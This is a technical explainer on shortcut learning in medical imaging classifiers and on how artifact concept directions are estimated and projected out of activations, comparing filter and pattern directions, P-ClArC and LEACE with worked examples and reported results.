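# Removing a learned concept direction from a medical model, and the risk to diagnostic information

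## What is a concept direction, and why remove one from a medical model?

Concept removal is a way to correct a trained neural network that bases its predictions partly on an irrelevant feature. In medical imaging, that feature may be a ruler beside a mole, a timestamp on an endoscopy image or the brightness of a scan. A developer looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents the feature, then either deletes it or trains the network further until it no longer affects the output. The method needs little labelling and little or no retraining. Its main risk is that the same direction may also carry information about disease, which the correction could remove too.

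The standard example comes from skin cancer. Researchers train classifiers on an archive of skin-lesion photographs published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reported colourful patches, which it describes as band-aids, in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A network can lower its training error by learning that a band-aid means a harmless lesion, and networks have done so. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a melanoma detector that uses a visible band-aid as evidence against melanoma.

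Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured how much harm this shortcut could do in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. They found patches, which they take to be colour calibration charts rather than band-aids, in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. They trained VGG16, a widely used image network, on 80% of the collection, then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out those where the patch covered the lesion. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the network detects, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Painting the patches out of benign images had a smaller effect, reducing specificity, the share of benign lesions that the network correctly clears, from 0.999 to 0.788. The network had therefore learned a good deal about lesions, but adding a patch was enough to outweigh this in most of the cancers.

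A feature like the patch, which should not influence the diagnosis, is an artifact, and a model's reliance on it is a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other names for the same thing, including spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans behavior". Clever Hans was a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

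Models also learn shortcuts outside dermatology. Networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital system had taken the image, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner as other shortcuts. Newer models that take both images and text have the same problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that blue and purple skin markings were among the cues used by one such model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, and checked this by adding blue and purple dots to pictures of plain skin.

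### Activations, head and direction

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A developer can cut the chain at any layer. Everything up to the cut is the feature extractor, which turns an image x into a vector a(x), the activations. Everything after the cut is the head, g, which turns the activations into a prediction. The whole model is then

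f(x) = g(a(x)).

The head receives a(x), not the image, so any information it uses about a band-aid must be in a(x). A correction that changes a(x) therefore changes the head's input.

A single neuron, which is one entry of a(x), seldom responds to band-aids and nothing else. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: several neurons often respond to the same concept, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A network also tends to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore usually assume that a concept corresponds to a weighted combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a band-aid to a picture moves its activations roughly along that direction.

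In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term concept activation vector (CAV) for such a direction. They collected images with and without the concept, fitted a flat boundary between the model's activations for the two groups, and took the vector perpendicular to that boundary. Other methods can give quite different directions.

Given a concept direction h, the dot product measures how much of the concept an image shows:

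score(x) = h · a(x) = h₁a₁(x) + h₂a₂(x) + … + hₘaₘ(x).

An invented example with three neurons shows the arithmetic. Let the band-aid direction be h = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which has length 1, and let a picture without a band-aid have activations (0.5, 1, 0.5). Its score is 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose that adding a band-aid moves the activations two units along h, to (2.1, 1, 1.7). The score is now 1.68 + 0 + 1.02 = 2.7, which is two units higher, and the second neuron's activation is unchanged. Because a clean picture can have a nonzero score, a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other images, such as the average over images known to be clean.

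The score can help find mislabelled images even before any correction to the model. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues ranked images by score so that a human annotator could check the likeliest ones first. The top-scoring examples they inspected among lesion photographs labelled as ruler-free and chest X-rays labelled as pacemaker-free did contain the artifact. Directions generally detected artifacts better than the best single neuron did. The choice of layer also mattered, since pacemakers were detectable in layers near the model's head but not in earlier ones. There may be no layer in which a flat boundary neatly separates images with a given artifact from those without it, so treating concepts as directions is an approximation that needs to be checked in each case.

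A direction for the artifact is harmless as long as the head ignores it. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) use a two-dimensional example to show how the head comes to use it. Two classes differ only in height, so a horizontal line separates them. If an artifact shifts some members of one class to the right, further training tilts the line, because horizontal position now also helps distinguish the classes. The tilted line still classifies every training example correctly, so training accuracy does not reveal the tilt.

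### Kinds of artifact

What a correction can achieve depends on two distinctions. One is whether the artifact is localized or spread over the whole image. A person could draw an outline around a ruler, band-aid or timestamp, but not around a colour shift or the noise of a particular scanner. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added an artifact of the second kind to X-rays of children's hands. In images from a single age group, they replaced each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 255, with 0.7v + 76.5, which brightens the whole picture, including the bones. In a second experiment, they hid a text message in the lowest-order bits of lesion photographs, where the eye can hardly see it. Such artifacts also occur naturally. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites earlier work in which MRI classifiers for Alzheimer's disease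 exploited patients' sex and race, although the relevant cues were not visually interpretable.

Artifacts also differ in whether they are related to the patient's condition. A scanner's watermark has nothing to do with the patient, but a dermatologist's ink mark does, because the dermatologist had a reason to draw it. So does a pacemaker, which appears more often in X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. Ink marks and pacemakers are evidence of what doctors have already thought or done. A classifier that flags a lesion because of the ink beside it therefore adds little to the dermatologist's judgement, and it may fail on a patient whom nobody has examined yet.

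Some cases fall between the two. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found a network that estimated bone age partly from the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the left hand. The marker itself is unrelated to age, but the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the marker looks larger beside a small child's hand and its relative size became a usable measure of age.

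### Why edit a trained model?

Anders and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, deleting the offending images and retraining, because it also discards any useful information in those images and because the original training may have been very expensive. In the collection that Nauta and colleagues used, deletion would remove 41% of all images. The objection is weaker for this archive, though, because enough benign lesions would remain. Rieger and colleagues trained one network without the patch images and another on everything, and on patch-free test images the first did slightly better, with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.59 against 0.56. With a rare disease or a small hospital collection, too few images would remain.

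Training on clean data also does not guarantee that a model will ignore the artifact. Nauta and colleagues kept all their images, painted artificial skin over the patches and retrained, so the new network had no patches to associate with benign lesions. Yet when they pasted patches into malignant images, its sensitivity dropped from 0.839 to 0.512. They suspect that the network's output was unreliable because the patches were unfamiliar. If that is right, a network needs some exposure to an artifact to learn to ignore it.

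Developers usually discover shortcuts one at a time, after training. According to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), hospitals record and label their data so inconsistently that tracking every possible artifact in advance is impractical. ISIC images, for example, contain rulers, ink marks and band-aids, and the rulers tend to lie beside malignant lesions. Fully retraining the model after each discovery is slow, requires the complete training set and, as Bareeva and colleagues warn, can strengthen shortcuts that nobody has labelled. Editing the finished model avoids much of this, because some edits require no training and others need only a few more passes through the data.

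The routes also need different labels. Deleting images requires a yes-or-no label for every training image. Painting an artifact out requires a mask that shows which pixels belong to it, as do methods that penalise a network for using those pixels. Masks are laborious to draw. Rieger and colleagues generated theirs by splitting each image into segments and keeping those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone, a rule that works for bright patches on pale skin but for little else. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks but had to enlarge them because some left the edge of the patch uncovered. A mask does not help with a spread-out artifact because it would cover the whole image, including the disease. A concept direction needs only yes-or-no labels on a sample of images, and it can represent a brightness shift as readily as a ruler. This is the strongest argument for using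 concept directions in medicine, where many artifacts come from equipment settings.

### Datasets and measures

Three datasets recur in the experiments. ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, some malignant and some benign. *CheXpert* (2019) contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, labeled for 14 findings. Experiments on artifacts often use a subset of 28,878 images that other researchers have labeled for whether a pacemaker is present. The Pediatric Bone Age dataset contains X-rays of children's hands, and the correction experiments usually divide the children's ages into five equal bands to make the task classification.

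The most direct measure is accuracy on two versions of the test data, one without the artifact and one with it in every image, so that it gives no clue to the diagnosis. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues drew a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, on 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019 and trained a VGG16 network on the altered dataset. The network was right on 85% of clean test images and 25% of those with the circle. Its false-alarm rate for melanoma rose from 4% to 88%.

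Natural artifacts tend to give smaller, less tidy gaps. *Reveal to Revise* cut band-aids out of real photographs and pasted them into others, and VGG16's score fell from 80.1% to 71.5%. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the shortcut, because a pasted band-aid can hide the lesion.

Another measure uses a relevance heatmap, which divides the credit for a prediction among the pixels by tracing the output back through the layers. The share of relevance on the artifact indicates how much the model relied on it. For the same VGG16 network, 45.5% of the relevance in images with a band-aid lay on the band-aid. The share was 24.2% for rulers and 18.4% for ink marks. The measure requires a mask of the artifact, so it cannot be applied to brightness.

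The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues (short for "testing with CAVs") has no such limit. It asks what happens to the output when the activations move a tiny step along the concept direction. For one image the answer is the slope

S(x) = ∇g(a(x)) · h,

where ∇g is the gradient of the head's output for the class in question. The score is the fraction of images for which this slope is positive. Kim and colleagues computed it over all images of one class, while Dreyer and colleagues compute it over the images that contain the artifact. At 0.5 the output rises for half of the images and falls for the other half, which counts as neutral. Higher values mean that the artifact mostly pushes the output up, and lower values that it mostly pushes it down. For the brightened hand X-rays, VGG-16 scored 0.86 before any correction, and ResNet-18, another common network, scored 1.00. Only the sign of the slope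 counts, so a score of 1.00 can come from a strong effect or from a faint one that always has the same sign. The result also depends on h pointing the right way.

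## How is the direction found, and how wrong can it be?

Developers usually estimate an artifact's direction from the activations of images with and without the artifact. A convolutional layer computes each of its features at every position on a grid over the image. Dreyer and colleagues keep only the highest value of each feature, so each image yields one number per feature regardless of where the artifact is. The two groups of images then form two sets of points in activation space. Two common methods of getting a direction from these sets can give results that differ by 45 degrees or more.

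### Two estimators

Let the label t be 1 for an image with the artifact and 0 for an image without it. The flat boundary that Kim and colleagues used comes from a linear classifier, which predicts the label from the activations:

t ≈ w · a(x) + b.

The weight vector w, which is perpendicular to that boundary, is the filter direction. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the w and b that minimise

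Σ (t − w · a(x) − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over all images and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Developers more often use a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. Logistic regression and lasso regression are other options. These methods count errors and penalise weights differently, but all of them aim to separate the groups.

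The other estimator turns the equation round and predicts the activations from the label:

a(x) ≈ t h + c.

Here h has one entry per neuron, the amount by which that neuron's activation tends to rise or fall when the artifact is present. A least-squares fit for each neuron gives the pattern direction,

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄) / (nσ²),

where n is the number of images, ā and t̄ are the average activations and the average label, and σ² is the variance of the labels. This is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the label variance. For a yes-or-no artifact it reduces to something simpler. If a share p of the images contains the artifact, and the groups with and without it have average activations m₁ and m₀, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) and the label variance is p(1 − p). Therefore

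h = m₁ − m₀.

The developer averages each group and subtracts one average from the other, with no penalty to tune. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a pattern-CAV, and Dreyer and colleagues call it a signal-CAV.

### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

The distinction comes from brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) is written for neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the relevant activity is. It warns that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

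Their simplest example has two measurements, which here can be two neurons:

a₁ = s + d and a₂ = d.

The concept s is 1 if the picture contains a band-aid and 0 otherwise. The disturbance d varies from picture to picture for reasons unrelated to band-aids, such as the lighting. Adding a band-aid changes the activations by (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the true direction. The pattern direction matches it because d has the same average in pictures with and without band-aids, so d cancels when the developer subtracts one group's average activations from the other's.

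A classifier that used only neuron 1 would detect band-aids poorly if d varied much more than s. Neuron 2 measures d by itself, so subtracting its activation from neuron 1's cancels the disturbance and leaves exactly s (a₁ − a₂ = s). The best classifier therefore has the weights (1, −1), which are of the same size even though band-aids have no effect on neuron 2.

This matters as soon as someone tries to remove the concept. Projecting the activations off a direction v replaces them with

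a′ = a − [(v · a) / (v · v)] v.

For the filter direction, v · a = s and v · v = 2, which gives

a′ = (s + d, d) − (s/2)(1, −1) = (s/2 + d, s/2 + d).

Half of the band-aid's effect remains in neuron 1, and the other half has moved to neuron 2, which carried none of it before. A head that adds the two neurons receives s + 2d both before and after the correction, so the correction has no effect on that head. Projecting off the pattern direction (1, 0) instead gives a′ = (0, d), which contains only the disturbance.

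The wrong direction also distorts the TCAV score. A head that uses only neuron 2 has gradient (0, 1) and cannot respond to band-aids. Its slope along the filter direction is (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1 for every image, which wrongly implies that band-aids always lower the output. Its slope along the pattern direction is correctly 0.

In this example the two directions are 45 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues analyse a noisier version, in which each neuron also has independent noise. If the shared disturbance has variance D and the independent noise has variance v, the weights that best separate the groups are proportional to (1, −D/(D + v)). The filter direction is 27 degrees off when the variances are equal, and the error approaches 45 degrees as D grows relative to v. The error can be larger still. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the group averages differ only in measurement 1,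 but the noise in the two measurements is negatively correlated. Measurement 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and measurement 2 has a correlation of only 0.04. The best classifier nevertheless gives measurement 2 twice the weight of measurement 1, which raises the correlation to 0.92. Its weight vector, (1, 2), is 63 degrees away from the true direction.

The solution of ridge regression shows where the discrepancy comes from in general. It is

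w = σ² (C + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ h,

where h is the pattern direction, I is the identity matrix and C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks h most along the directions in which the activations vary most. The filter and pattern directions are sure to be parallel only if all neurons vary equally and independently, which is hardly ever true of a trained network. The angle between them always stays below 90 degrees, but it can come arbitrarily close. A very large λ would bring the filter back towards the pattern, but developers normally choose λ to classify well, so they have no reason to go that far.

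Haufe and colleagues measured the error on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 sensors and a true pattern that they had set. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with that pattern. Penalties raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76. Multiplying the same weights by the data's covariance matrix, which converts a filter into its pattern, raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99.

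Differences in scale between neurons cause a similar error. If one neuron's activations become 1,000 times larger, the artifact's effect on that neuron and the corresponding entry of the pattern direction also become 1,000 times larger. The neuron's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller, because the smaller weight on the larger activations gives the same prediction. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the neurons before fitting brought filter directions closer to the true direction, though not as close as pattern directions.

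### Measuring the error in trained networks

Nobody knows the true direction in a real network beforehand, but researchers can measure it for any artifact that they are able to insert. They take a clean image x, make a copy x̃ with the artifact, and run both through the network. The change in activations is

Δa(x) = a(x̃) − a(x),

and the alignment of an estimated direction h is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

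alignment = h · Δa(x) / (‖h‖ ‖Δa(x)‖).

A value of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Dreyer and colleagues did this for the brightened hand X-rays, the lesion photographs with a hidden message, and everyday photographs with a timestamp. They estimated each direction from images of a single class, so that the groups with and without the artifact would not also differ in diagnosis or age band. On VGG-16, the pattern direction had an alignment of more than 0.9 with the average change over all images, while directions from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression stayed below 0.6. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since they tried regularisation settings from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. An alignment of 0.6 corresponds to an error of 53 degrees and 0.9 to an error of 26 degrees, so even the better estimate may be noticeably off.

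Alignment with the change in each individual image was lower, although the pattern direction often still scored about twice as high as the others. Some images hardly change when the artifact is added. For example, a black timestamp is nearly invisible on a dark background, and brightening an already bright X-ray makes little difference. In such cases, the small remaining Δa has little to do with the artifact's usual effect.

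Heatmaps cannot replace this measurement. Dreyer and colleagues also traced the score h · a(x) back to the pixels to produce heatmaps of which parts of an image raised it. For these three artifacts, the heatmaps highlighted the artifact about equally well whichever estimator produced the direction, even though the alignments differed widely.

*Navigating Neural Space* extended the comparison to more layers and networks. The researchers added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019 and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age band. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern direction aligned better with the true change, while the SVM direction better separated the changed images from the unchanged ones. Six other convolutional networks showed the same trends. Most of the neurons with the largest entries in the pattern direction responded to the timestamp, while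 those in the filter directions included unrelated neurons.

These tests suit the pattern direction. When researchers choose at random which images of a class receive the artifact, the difference between the group averages estimates the average change the artifact causes, so high alignment is expected. In hospital data, where artifacts are not assigned at random, photographs with a ruler may differ from those without one in other ways, including the disease itself, and the difference between the averages includes those differences too.

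In a more practical test, Pahde and colleagues checked whether a better estimate of the direction leads to a better correction. They trained networks further with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated direction, then measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artifact. The table gives these accuracies in percent, and "Best filter" is the highest from any of the four classifiers.

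| Network | Brightened hand X-rays: uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern | Lesions with timestamp: uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 28 | 37 | 69 |
| ResNet50 | 48 | 55 | 59 | 51 | 69 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46 | 75 | 75 | 55 | 67 | 72 |
| Vision Transformer | 38 | 62 | 61 | 67 | 72 | 73 |

The choice of direction made a large difference for VGG16 on the timestamps, where every filter direction left most of the shortcut in place. It also affected accuracy on clean images. On the clean hand X-ray test set, the SVM direction reduced VGG16's accuracy from 78% to 69%, while the pattern direction left it at 78%. In the other three networks, the pattern direction was between one point worse and five points better than the best filter direction. With real band-aids in ISIC2019, the two kinds of direction performed similarly. VGG16's accuracy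 rose from 75% to 79% with the pattern direction and to 78% with the best filters, and the other networks changed little with either. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet50 had relied little on band-aids to begin with.

The pattern direction is the safer default for a correction because it was rarely worse and sometimes much better. How much it helps depends on the network, and a developer cannot tell in advance whether a particular network will behave like VGG16 or the Vision Transformer.

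### Which layer?

Both estimators require choosing a layer, and there is no settled rule for doing so. Early layers tend to represent simple properties such as colours and edges, and later ones objects such as band-aids. This suggests using an early layer for a colour shift and a late one for a pacemaker, which fits the earlier finding that pacemakers were detectable only near the model's head. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer for every artifact, including brightness, reasoning that it probably separates concepts best. They acknowledge that this may not always be the best choice and leave the question open.

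The best layer may also depend on what the direction is used for. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues used directions both to find images with an artifact and to mark where in the image it was. The best layer for locating an artifact was not always the best for finding the images that contained it. It also varied by artifact, with middle layers better for locating a timestamp and earlier layers better for locating the black circle of a microscope. They treat the layer as a setting to tune, and warn that a poor choice can make entanglement worse.

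Both estimators can fail without warning. The pattern formula takes the difference between two averages, so it returns a vector even at a layer where the artifact has no consistent direction. If the artifact can be inserted into images, the alignment test can check for this problem. When Δa points in a different direction in each image, no single direction at that layer will represent the artifact well.

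### Wrong labels and few examples

The labels themselves are often wrong, since people overlook small rulers and faint ink. For the pattern direction, random errors do limited damage. Suppose that a fraction q of the images labelled as containing the artifact do not contain it, and are otherwise ordinary clean images. The average of that group moves from m₁ to (1 − q)m₁ + qm₀, and the difference between the groups becomes

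(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀).

The vector is shorter but points the same way, and a projection depends only on the vector's direction. An SVM is more vulnerable to mislabelling, because its boundary depends mainly on the images closest to it or on the wrong side of it, and mislabelled images are likely to be among these.

Pahde and colleagues confirmed this on VGG16 with the timestamped lesions. As they mislabelled more clean images as timestamped, the alignment of the filter directions fell quickly, while that of the pattern direction stayed high. The pattern direction also remained more accurate when they reduced the number of known timestamped images, which is useful for rare artifacts, since a hospital may have only a few examples. However, systematic labelling errors can still distort the pattern direction. If annotators regularly mistake dark hairs for ruler marks, the average of the "ruler" group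 will shift towards hair, and so will the direction.

The direction can also be found without labels. The same researchers applied CRAFT, a method that breaks activations down into recurring components, and compared each component with the true timestamp direction. The best component was closer to the true direction than the SVM direction was, but not as close as the pattern direction. Someone still has to look through the components to recognise the artifact, and there may be no component for it.

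### Finding images is a different task

Filter directions remain the better choice for finding the images that contain an artifact. In the two-neuron example, a picture with a band-aid and d = 0 has activations (1, 0), and a clean picture with d = 3 has activations (3, 3). The filter score a₁ − a₂ cancels the disturbance d, so the band-aid picture correctly scores higher, with 1 against 0. The pattern score is just a₁, which includes the disturbance, so the clean picture gets 3 and the band-aid picture only 1. However, the a₂ term that cancels the disturbance also makes the filter vector a poor description of how the band-aid changes the activations.

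A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its weight vector is fit for a correction. Pahde and colleagues showed this with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which they made a single part, such as the beak or the wing, determine the class. A network can only succeed by using that part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from the neutral 0.5. Pattern directions gave the most extreme score possible for every class in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Filter directions gave less extreme scores, although most of the classifiers they came from were more than 90% accurate on new images.

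A developer can use both estimators in turn. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues recommend SVM weights for finding affected images and pattern directions for correcting the model. Starting from a small set of known examples, they repeatedly rank and inspect the images, correcting the labels and refitting the direction after each round. Once the labels stop changing, the developer can compute the pattern direction from the corrected groups and use it to correct the model.

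## What does projecting features off a direction do to a prediction?

Once a developer has a direction for the artifact, the simplest correction is to give every image the same score along that direction. Anders and colleagues call this Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC). The developer computes one average and inserts a fixed calculation between the chosen layer and the head, with no further training of the weights.

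### The calculation

Let v be the artifact's direction, scaled to length 1, and let m be the average activations of images without the artifact. For an image with activations a, the edit is

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − m).

The product vᵀ(a − m) is the dot product v · (a − m), a single number that measures how far the image lies from the average clean image along the artifact's direction. The edit subtracts that many units of v.

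Suppose that a layer has two features, the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the clean average is m = (1, 0). A photograph with a ruler has activations a = (3, 2). Its difference from the clean average is (2, 2), and the dot product with v is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. The edit therefore subtracts 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.68, 2.24), which gives

a′ = (1.32, −0.24).

A head that outputs the first feature now gives 1.32 instead of 3. The projection lowers the photograph's score along v from 3.4 to 0.6, the score of the clean average, and leaves its position perpendicular to v unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues derive the same formula for a′ by finding the activation closest to a among all those with the same score as the clean average.

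The term m matters because clean images do not normally have a score of zero. Without it, the edit would set every score to zero and move the average clean image from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The head's output for that image would drop from 1 to 0.64, even though the image contains no artifact. With m, the average clean image does not move, and a frozen head receives scores of the size it received in training.

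In the two-class example of Anders and colleagues, an artifact tilts the line between the classes. Using the clean average as the reference point leaves the corrected line a little too close to the class that contained the artifact. Using the average of all images in that class instead would move the line towards the middle, but it would also change the outputs for clean images.

### What the edit assumes

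P-ClArC assumes that adding the artifact to an image moves the image's activations along v, and that every other concept lies at right angles to v.

If adding a ruler to a photograph moves its activations by exactly k units along v, the edit removes the ruler's whole effect. The ruler raises v · (a − m) by k, so the edit subtracts k more units of v, and the photograph ends up with the same a′ as a copy without the ruler. Any head, however complicated, then makes the same prediction for both.

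An error in the direction weakens this result. If the true change is at an angle θ to v, the edit leaves a remainder sin θ times as long as the change. At the alignments Dreyer and colleagues measured on VGG-16, projecting off a classifier's direction would leave more than 80% of the length of the average change, and projecting off a pattern direction would leave less than 44%. The remainder's effect on the prediction depends on how strongly the head responds to it.

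If nothing but the artifact varied along v, as the assumption about other concepts requires, every clean image would have the same score as m, and the edit would not change it. A clean image at (1.8, −0.6) has the same score as m because its difference from m is perpendicular to v. Another clean image, at (2.2, 1.6), lies two units from m along v, perhaps because pale skin affects the same features as a reflection of the camera's light. The edit moves it to (1, 0) and reduces the head's output from 2.2 to 1, even though the image has no artifact.

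P-ClArC assumes that clean images do not vary along the artifact's direction, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. Bareeva and colleagues checked it on a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC2019 and found that clean photographs do vary along the direction for light reflections. P-ClArC can therefore reduce accuracy on images that never contained the artifact.

### The same edit as a change of weights

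Let the head be linear, with output w · a + b, where w now stands for the head's weights. Putting a′ in place of a gives

w · a′ + b = [w − (w · v)v] · a + (w · v)(v · m) + b.

This is another linear head, with weights w′ = w − (w · v)v and constant b′ = b + (w · v)(v · m). In the example, the head that outputs the first feature has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Since w · v = 0.6, the new weights are (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), and the new constant is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The new head gives 1.92 − 0.96 + 0.36 = 1.32 on the unedited activations (3, 2), as before.

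The developer can therefore store the correction in the weights and delete the extra layer. A deeper head usually begins with a linear layer that has one weight vector per output neuron, and the same replacement works for each vector. If a nonlinear function comes first, the developer can instead change the weights of the layer that produces a, as long as the edit applies directly to that layer's output. A correction stored in the weights applies to every image, whereas with a separate layer the developer could also apply it only to images that seem to contain the artifact.

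Subtracting the old output from the new one shows what happens to a single prediction:

change in output = −(w · v) × [v · (a − m)].

The factor w · v measures how strongly the head relies on the direction, and v · (a − m) measures how far the image's score exceeds the clean average. The prediction changes only if both are nonzero. For the ruler photograph, the change is −0.6 × 2.8 = −1.68.

In a model with several classes, each class has its own weights. Suppose the weights for "benign" have a component of 0.5 along a band-aid direction, the weights for "melanoma" have a component of −0.3, and a photograph scores two units above the clean average along that direction. The edit lowers the benign output by 1 and raises the melanoma output by 0.6. A cancer that the network had classed as benign because of the band-aid may now be classed correctly. A benign lesion with the same score for a reason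 other than a band-aid is shifted towards melanoma by the same amount.

For a linear head, w · v is also the slope that determines the TCAV score, and the new weights make it zero. The slope along v is also zero for a nonlinear head, because moving a along v no longer changes a′. After P-ClArC, the model will therefore always pass a test of sensitivity along v, even if v is a poor estimate of the artifact's direction.

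### Several artifacts at once

For several artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues collect the directions as the columns of a matrix V and use

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − m),

where m is now the average over images that contain none of the artifacts. The inverse exists as long as no direction is a combination of the others.

The matrix (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and m = (0, 0, 0), an image with activations (2, 1, 5) has a score of 2 along each direction. Subtracting both 2v₁ and 2v₂ gives (−1.2, −0.6, 5), which overshoots because part of v₂ points the same way as v₁. Applying the single-artifact edit twice also fails. Removing v₁ gives (0, 1, 5), but then removing v₂ gives (−0.48, 0.36, 5), which again has a nonzero score along v₁. The joint formula gives (0, 0, 5), which has a score of zero along both directions.

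Projecting off each additional direction removes one more dimension from the activations, including any disease information along it. If the directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the developer can subtract the components one by one.

### When does a concept count as linearly removed?

P-ClArC makes every score along v equal, but a classifier might still detect the artifact from other combinations of features. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter goal called linear guardedness. The edited activations meet it if no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the losses used in logistic regression and SVMs.

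The definition seems to require checking every possible classifier, but Belrose and colleagues prove that it comes down to one calculation. Let t be 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for the rest, let p be the share of images with it, and let m₁′ and m₀′ be the two groups' average edited activations. The covariance between activations and label is

Cov(a′, t) = p(1 − p)(m₁′ − m₀′).

It is zero exactly when the two averages are equal, and this is also exactly when the concept is guarded.

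Both groups have the same average activations, so a classifier with output u · a′ + c has the same average output for both. For a convex loss, the average loss within each group is never lower than the loss at that average output. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives the average output for every image.

Equal averages are also necessary. Take a logistic regression that starts with all weights at zero and predicts the probability p for every image. The derivative of its average loss with respect to the weights is

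E[(p − t)a′] = −Cov(a′, t),

where E denotes the average over all images. If the covariance is not zero, a small step of the weights in its direction lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best available.

If a model's edited activations guard an artifact, any linear head must give the same average output to images with and without it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and for the chest tube used to treat it. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. If the edited activations guard the tube, every linear score for pneumothorax must have the same average in both groups, although the disease is eight times as common in one of them. Guardedness is therefore a stricter condition than ignoring the tube. A head that ignored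 the tube would still give the tube group higher scores on average, because more of those patients have the disease.

### Why the pattern direction guards and a filter direction usually does not

P-ClArC is an example of a wider family of edits of the form a′ = Pa + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. Adding a constant does not affect a covariance, so

Cov(a′, t) = P Cov(a, t) = p(1 − p)Ph,

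where h = m₁ − m₀ is the pattern direction. The edit guards the concept exactly when Ph = 0, which means that P must delete the pattern direction.

For a projection off v, Ph equals h − (v · h)v, which is zero only if v is parallel to h. If the developer uses the pattern direction itself, a single subtraction removes the whole difference between the groups, however many neurons respond to the artifact, and the average of the artifact images moves to m₀, the clean average. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this method mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*.

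A filter direction is rarely parallel to the pattern direction h. In the earlier two-neuron example, where a₁ = s + d and a₂ = d, the pattern direction is h = (1, 0), and projecting off the filter direction (1, −1) leaves Ph = (½, ½). The group averages still differ by half a unit in each neuron. Anders and colleagues took v from the weights of an SVM, which give a filter direction, so their original version of P-ClArC does not generally guard the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues use pattern directions instead.

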